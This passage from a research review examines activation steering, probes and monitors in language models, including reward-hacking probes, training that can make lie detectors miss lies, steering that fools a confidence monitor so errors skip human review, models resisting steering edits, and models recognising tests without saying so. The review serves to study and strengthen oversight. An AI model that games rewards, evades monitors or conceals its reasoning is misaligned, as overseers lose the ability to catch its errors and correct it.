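Anand then checked whether the model was still most reliable when its preference was strongest, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC ranks decisions from strongest to weakest preference and averages the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on, so lower is better. Suppose a model makes four decisions and one is wrong. If the wrong decision has the weakest preference, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, with an average of about 0.06. If it has the strongest preference, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with an average of about 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but in the second the strength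 of the preference is a poor guide to when to trust the model.

The table compares AURC with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and with perplexity.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random weight changes of matched size | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 MEMIT edits | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 gentle LoRA edits | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
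| Severe random weight changes | 37.25% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

General damage to the model could explain much of the LoRA result. Anand emphasises this result because MMLU accuracy didn't change, but perplexity almost tripled, and random changes that raised perplexity by nearly as much had most of the same effect on AURC. The MEMIT result is better evidence of a specific side effect, since MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly.

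The problem also appeared when the model answered questions using retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after LoRA. The test was deliberately harsh, with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one for every question. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the rise in AURC after LoRA ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

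The weight a model gives to a document is part of its ongoing computation, so these fact edits changed a process state they were not meant to change. This agrees with SCIURus, which found that recall and confidence overlap within the network. But the edits changed this state without controlling it. LoRA made the model more inclined to keep its original answer, while MEMIT made it slightly more inclined to accept the passage.

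### Which targets steer reliably?

Studies that apply one steering method to many targets tend to find that process states are easier to control than stored facts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting in Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 88.7. A public figure's persona isn't a single fact, but the result suggests that a fixed vector is better at strengthening a broad tendency than at adding detailed content.

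*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three small models. As steering strength increased, success rose and then fell. Concrete features such as emoji use and punctuation were harder to steer than more abstract ones. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and prompts, so testing two targets at one strength could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Braun (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when activations for the two kinds of behaviour were well separated along the vector. Researchers could calculate both measures for an error direction before steering with it. If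 algebra mistakes and misread questions shift activations in different directions, their average may be a poor vector for correcting either.

Results also vary between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many didn't improve. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 44% to 39%. Yuan and colleagues report steering results for two Qwen models, which is limited evidence for a general boundary between facts and error signals.

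### A matched experiment

A fair test would edit a fact, an intermediate value and a quality signal in the same model and the same kind of problem. Suppose the question is how many legs seven spiders and four chickens have in total. The model has to recall that a spider has eight legs, calculate 7 × 8 = 56 and add the chickens' eight legs to get 64. Before the experiment, researchers would train the model to write "continue" or "check" after each step.

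| Target | Original value | Edited value | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact: legs on one spider | 8 | 6 | The total becomes 50 |
| Intermediate value: legs on seven spiders | 56 | 42 | The total becomes 50 |
| Quality signal: state of the solution | On course | Off course | The model writes "check" |

Each target has two possible values, so each edit supplies one bit. Editing the fact and editing the intermediate value should produce the same total, but their effects on a later question in the same prompt should differ. If that question is how many legs three spiders have, editing the recalled fact should change the answer to 18, while editing the intermediate value should leave it at 24.

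The researchers would make each edit at one token and repeat the experiment at every layer, since the three kinds of information may be strongest at different depths. They would try a difference-in-means vector and an optimised one, using the same number of training examples for each target. They would limit every edit to the size of natural differences at that layer, much as Muratore and Mathis did, and use random vectors of the same size to measure how much any disturbance changes the output. To test whether the model computes with the edited value, they would change the next operation, as Shih and colleagues did in their register experiment.

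The researchers would score every edit on whether the next relevant token changes as expected and whether the completed solution does. For the quality signal, the completed solution is most informative when the model has made a real mistake, such as writing 7 × 8 = 54. Switching the signal to "off course" should then make the model check the step and, if it can, replace 54 with 56. The researchers would need about 390 problems in each condition to detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% with reasonable confidence, far more than Yuan and colleagues seem to have used for patching.

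If the three targets did equally well, the original contrast would mostly reflect the difference in editing methods. If only the quality signal failed to change the next token, even after optimisation, Yuan and colleagues' claim would have much stronger support. If the edit made the model write "check" but didn't lead to a correct total, the signal would be causal, and the remaining problem would be the model's ability to repair its work.

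Training the model to write "check" could itself create a link between the signal and the model's behaviour. Shih and colleagues could edit the hidden bit only in a model they had trained to write it out. The researchers should therefore also test a model without this training and measure how often it rechecks a step unprompted.

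## What can activation edits be trusted to control?

Developers can use a quality signal before they know whether the model itself uses it. They can monitor the signal, train the model on it, or steer the model along it during generation.

| Use | What happens | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A poor reading triggers abstention, review or another attempt | Fewer errors get through, at an acceptable cost in false alarms |
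| Training signal | Training rewards outputs that get good readings | Outputs improve by a separate measure, and the reading stays accurate |
| Lever | An edit changes the signal during generation | Behaviour improves by a separate measure, with few side effects |

Monitoring and training require only a good reading of the activations. Steering also requires later layers to respond usefully to the edit, which Yuan and colleagues couldn't achieve.

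### Monitoring

Probes that choose among several complete answers have had mixed results, but a monitor can also check one answer claim by claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this for long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the factual claims in the text, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is false. When the estimate exceeds 0.7, the system asks the model, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct the claim.

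On held-out claims whose boundaries another model had already marked, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In actual use, where the first probe had to find the claims, about 85% of the claims the second probe flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. The model corrected 22% of the false claims the second probe caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. At these rates, the monitor would flag about 132 claims, 112 of them false. The model would deal properly with about 65 of those false claims, leaving about 135 of the original 200. A high AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a monitor will remove, because that also depends on the threshold and on what the model does after an alarm.

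Inserting the corrections into the answer also led the model to make fewer false claims in the text that followed. Even without extra training, Gemma made roughly 30% fewer false claims when the system inserted corrections this way.

A monitor can also stop a run instead of requesting a repair. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Prasad and colleagues work, describes probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). In reward hacking, a model earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. Goodfire found a difference-in-means direction using simple made-up code examples, and ordinary web text about cheating and gaming a metric also activated it strongly. The probes caught some cases that a language model missed when it checked the written reasoning.

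This evidence shows that reward hacking is decodable, which is a weaker claim than the title's claim that models "know". Decodability is enough for a monitor, and the company suggests pausing suspicious runs and repairing tasks that encourage shortcuts. But it also reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. At 96%, a monitor could be right 96% of the time by flagging every run, and pausing every flagged run would stop almost all the work. At such rates, finding the faulty tasks seems more useful than pausing runs.

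### Training on a reading

Prasad and colleagues also used probes to train the model. Two further probes estimated whether the model had properly retracted or corrected a false claim. The reward was this estimate multiplied by legibility and relevance scores from the original Gemma. Reinforcement learning then made highly rewarded responses more likely.

The complete system, which also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on later text and 13 from resolving the claims themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious.

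The main attraction of using probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web searches would have cost about $344,000. When the system chose among 256 attempts, choices based on the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's written ratings of its own attempts.

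However, training a model on a probe's reading can make the reading less accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the reading is the sum of an answer's quality and its polish. If all answers are equally polished, the reading ranks them correctly by quality. But if polish is easier to improve than quality, training may produce one answer with a quality of 2 and a polish of 1, and another with a quality of 1 and a polish of 3. The second answer is worse but gets the higher reading, 4 against 3.

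The problem can be more direct when training adjusts the activations that the probe reads. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty λp, where p = σ(w·h + b) is the probe's estimate that something is wrong. The penalty changes with the activation h at the rate

λp(1 − p)w

Training therefore pushes the activation along −w, the same direction a researcher would use to steer away from the error signal. This push lowers the reading whether or not it improves the text.

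*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this kind of penalty on Gemma 3 1B. Training on toxic internet comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 after training without it. New probes trained on the finished model scored 0.96 to 0.97, so its activations still contained the information needed to detect toxicity.

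They also tried direct preference optimization. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. The response the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred answer, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected answer. Here the probe only ranks finished responses, and training doesn't adjust activations through it. The table compares this with ranking by a classifier that reads only the text. Before training, 23% of responses were toxic.

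| What ranked the responses | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of probes kept out of training | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Probes remained more accurate when probes had ranked the responses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that the probes use, but the evidence is thin. They ran each condition once, on a small model, and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so toxicity rates of 11% and 14% differ by only three responses. They also cite experiments in which training with a lie detector produced either honest models or models whose lies the detector no longer caught, depending on the set-up.

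Retraining a probe works well only if someone can still label new examples correctly. Toxicity is easy to label because a classifier can detect it in the text. A hidden intention or an error in a long proof would be much harder to label, and these are the cases in which reading activations would be most valuable.

Prasad and colleagues reduced the problem by running the new model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and taking readings from that copy. During training, the new model could not raise its reward by changing its activations unless its text also changed. After training, readings from the new model were as effective as those from the frozen copy at selecting good corrections. The researchers caution that further optimisation could change this. Gemini also supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so neither would reveal an error that Gemini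 consistently makes, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

### Moving the gauge

Steering can make a reading unreliable even without any training. Yuan and colleagues draw a comparison with a thermometer. Cooling it would leave the patient just as ill and mislead the doctor.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a probe reads its confidence in each answer. The confidence is 0.9 for 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.3 for the other 500, of which 150 are right. The model's accuracy is 60%, the same as its average confidence. The system sends every answer below 0.5 to a human reviewer, so the 50 wrong answers at 0.9 go unchecked.

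Now suppose a developer steers the model towards high confidence, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every reading but doesn't change any answer.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for the stronger 500 answers | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reading for the weaker 500 answers | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Average confidence | 60% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC of confidence for right answers | 0.81 | 0.81 |
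| Answers sent for review | 500 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that get through unchecked | 50 | 400 |

The model now appears more reliable, but eight times as many wrong answers go unreviewed. The developer would not see the problem in the AUROC because the edit left the order of the readings unchanged. In this example, raising the threshold to 0.7 would restore the reviews. A real edit might shift some readings more than others, and the developer would then need newly labelled answers to find a safe threshold.

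The example is simplified, but Miao and Ungar did much the same when they raised Llama's stated confidence without changing how it solved the problems. A developer who wants to both steer and monitor a model could put the probe at a layer before the edit. The edit would then affect the probe's readings only through the text the model goes on to write.

Steering can still be useful when the behaviour itself is the goal. Kumaran and colleagues could make a model abstain more or less often, and Jiang and colleagues could change how readily a model backtracked. Both groups could observe the behaviour without relying on the signal they had steered. Someone who wants better answers would have to measure accuracy separately and compare the edit with simpler ways of getting the same result.

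### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, made this comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0. For each method and concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on one set of instructions and tested it on another.

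| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
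| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. This broadens what Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness, and is another reason not to judge a signal by steering along a probe's weights. ReFT-r1 detected concepts equally well but steered more than five times as effectively, presumably because its training rewarded both. Prompting scored about 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger, while the difference in means scored 0.24 in both.

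AxBench is good evidence that simple steering is a weak way to introduce a topic into a response. It is weaker evidence about process states, since prompting can easily get a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge but can't directly set its confidence. Its concepts also came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader states.

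*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of style and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions while adopting one of 14 styles, such as humorous or concise. The paper compared a short instruction in the prompt with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that automatically selects sparse-autoencoder features and sets their values.

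| Model and method | Style (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, but it also made the models much less accurate. Steering the smaller model towards an educational style reduced its accuracy to 25%, about the level of guessing on four-choice questions. The researchers counted responses without a clear answer as wrong, so part of the loss reflects incoherent output rather than lost knowledge. Weaker edits might have reduced accuracy less. Still, the larger model lost 14 points, which would rule out this method for most tasks that require correct answers.

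### Side effects on other behaviour

Accuracy tests can miss changes in how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusal, hallucination and social bias, using five methods. They then tested the models on behaviours that they had not targeted. Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

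effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

An edit that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.7 has an effectiveness of 0.25. They call the shift in other behaviours entanglement.

Removing a difference-in-means direction throughout the network was the most effective method on average, but it also caused the most entanglement. Much of its lead may come from refusal, which it changed easily. False claims about facts outside the prompt were the hardest target, and steering barely reduced them in Qwen.

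Edits usually had small effects on reasoning tests and on TruthfulQA, the tests that earlier studies had mostly used to look for side effects. They had larger effects on sycophancy, meaning uncritical agreement with the user, and on how often the models described themselves as having human traits. A developer who checked only factual accuracy could therefore miss that an edit had made the model more sycophantic.

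Conditional steering often reduced these side effects with little loss of effectiveness. It applies the edit only when a prompt's activations resemble those for the targeted kind of request, much like the methods that steer only when a probe predicts failure. Siu and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens and didn't let the models reason first, so side effects in long solutions could be quite different.

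### When the model resists the edit

Longer responses also give a model time to undo part of an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. One prompt asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while the model was steered towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on.

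Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of these restarts improved the answer, for a success rate of 3.8%. This rate was below 1% in four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. These figures include only explicit restarts, so they would exclude responses in which a model drifted back to the subject without comment.

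To look for the cause, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features that differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that didn't. Setting these features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. The 26 features evidently contribute to self-correction, but most of it remained without them.

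A control experiment suggests that much of the effect comes from the model responding to off-topic text rather than detecting the interference in its own activations. The researchers gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering, as though it had just written them. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matched comparison, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50%. Off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the steering itself made restarts rarer and less successful.

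The preceding text explains less of what happens after a restart. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues kept the steering on and scored how relevant the continuation was. The average score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent relevant text accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the restart or from some internal resistance to the edit.

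They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction. The model then restarted more often, but the same share of restarts improved the answer. They tested only one training recipe, but anyone who treated restarts as a sign of better self-monitoring would have been misled here, much as in the confidence example.

Developers who run only a short test may overestimate how long an edit lasts. A model that resists edits could also counteract one meant to make it safer, since these experiments provide no evidence that it can distinguish helpful edits from harmful ones.

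### Current practice

Companies already use activation readings in their safety work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has shifted its interpretability team towards research that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

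This makes it more urgent, Lindsey argues, to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

Vitenko built a steering vector using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that explains activations in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The explanations revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods, which matters because the tool is trained only to produce explanations from which a second network can reconstruct the activation, and such explanations can still contain false statements.

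One of the easiest ways to check an explanation of a model's activations is to compare it with the model's written reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, activation monitors become more necessary, but the monitors' mistakes become harder to find.
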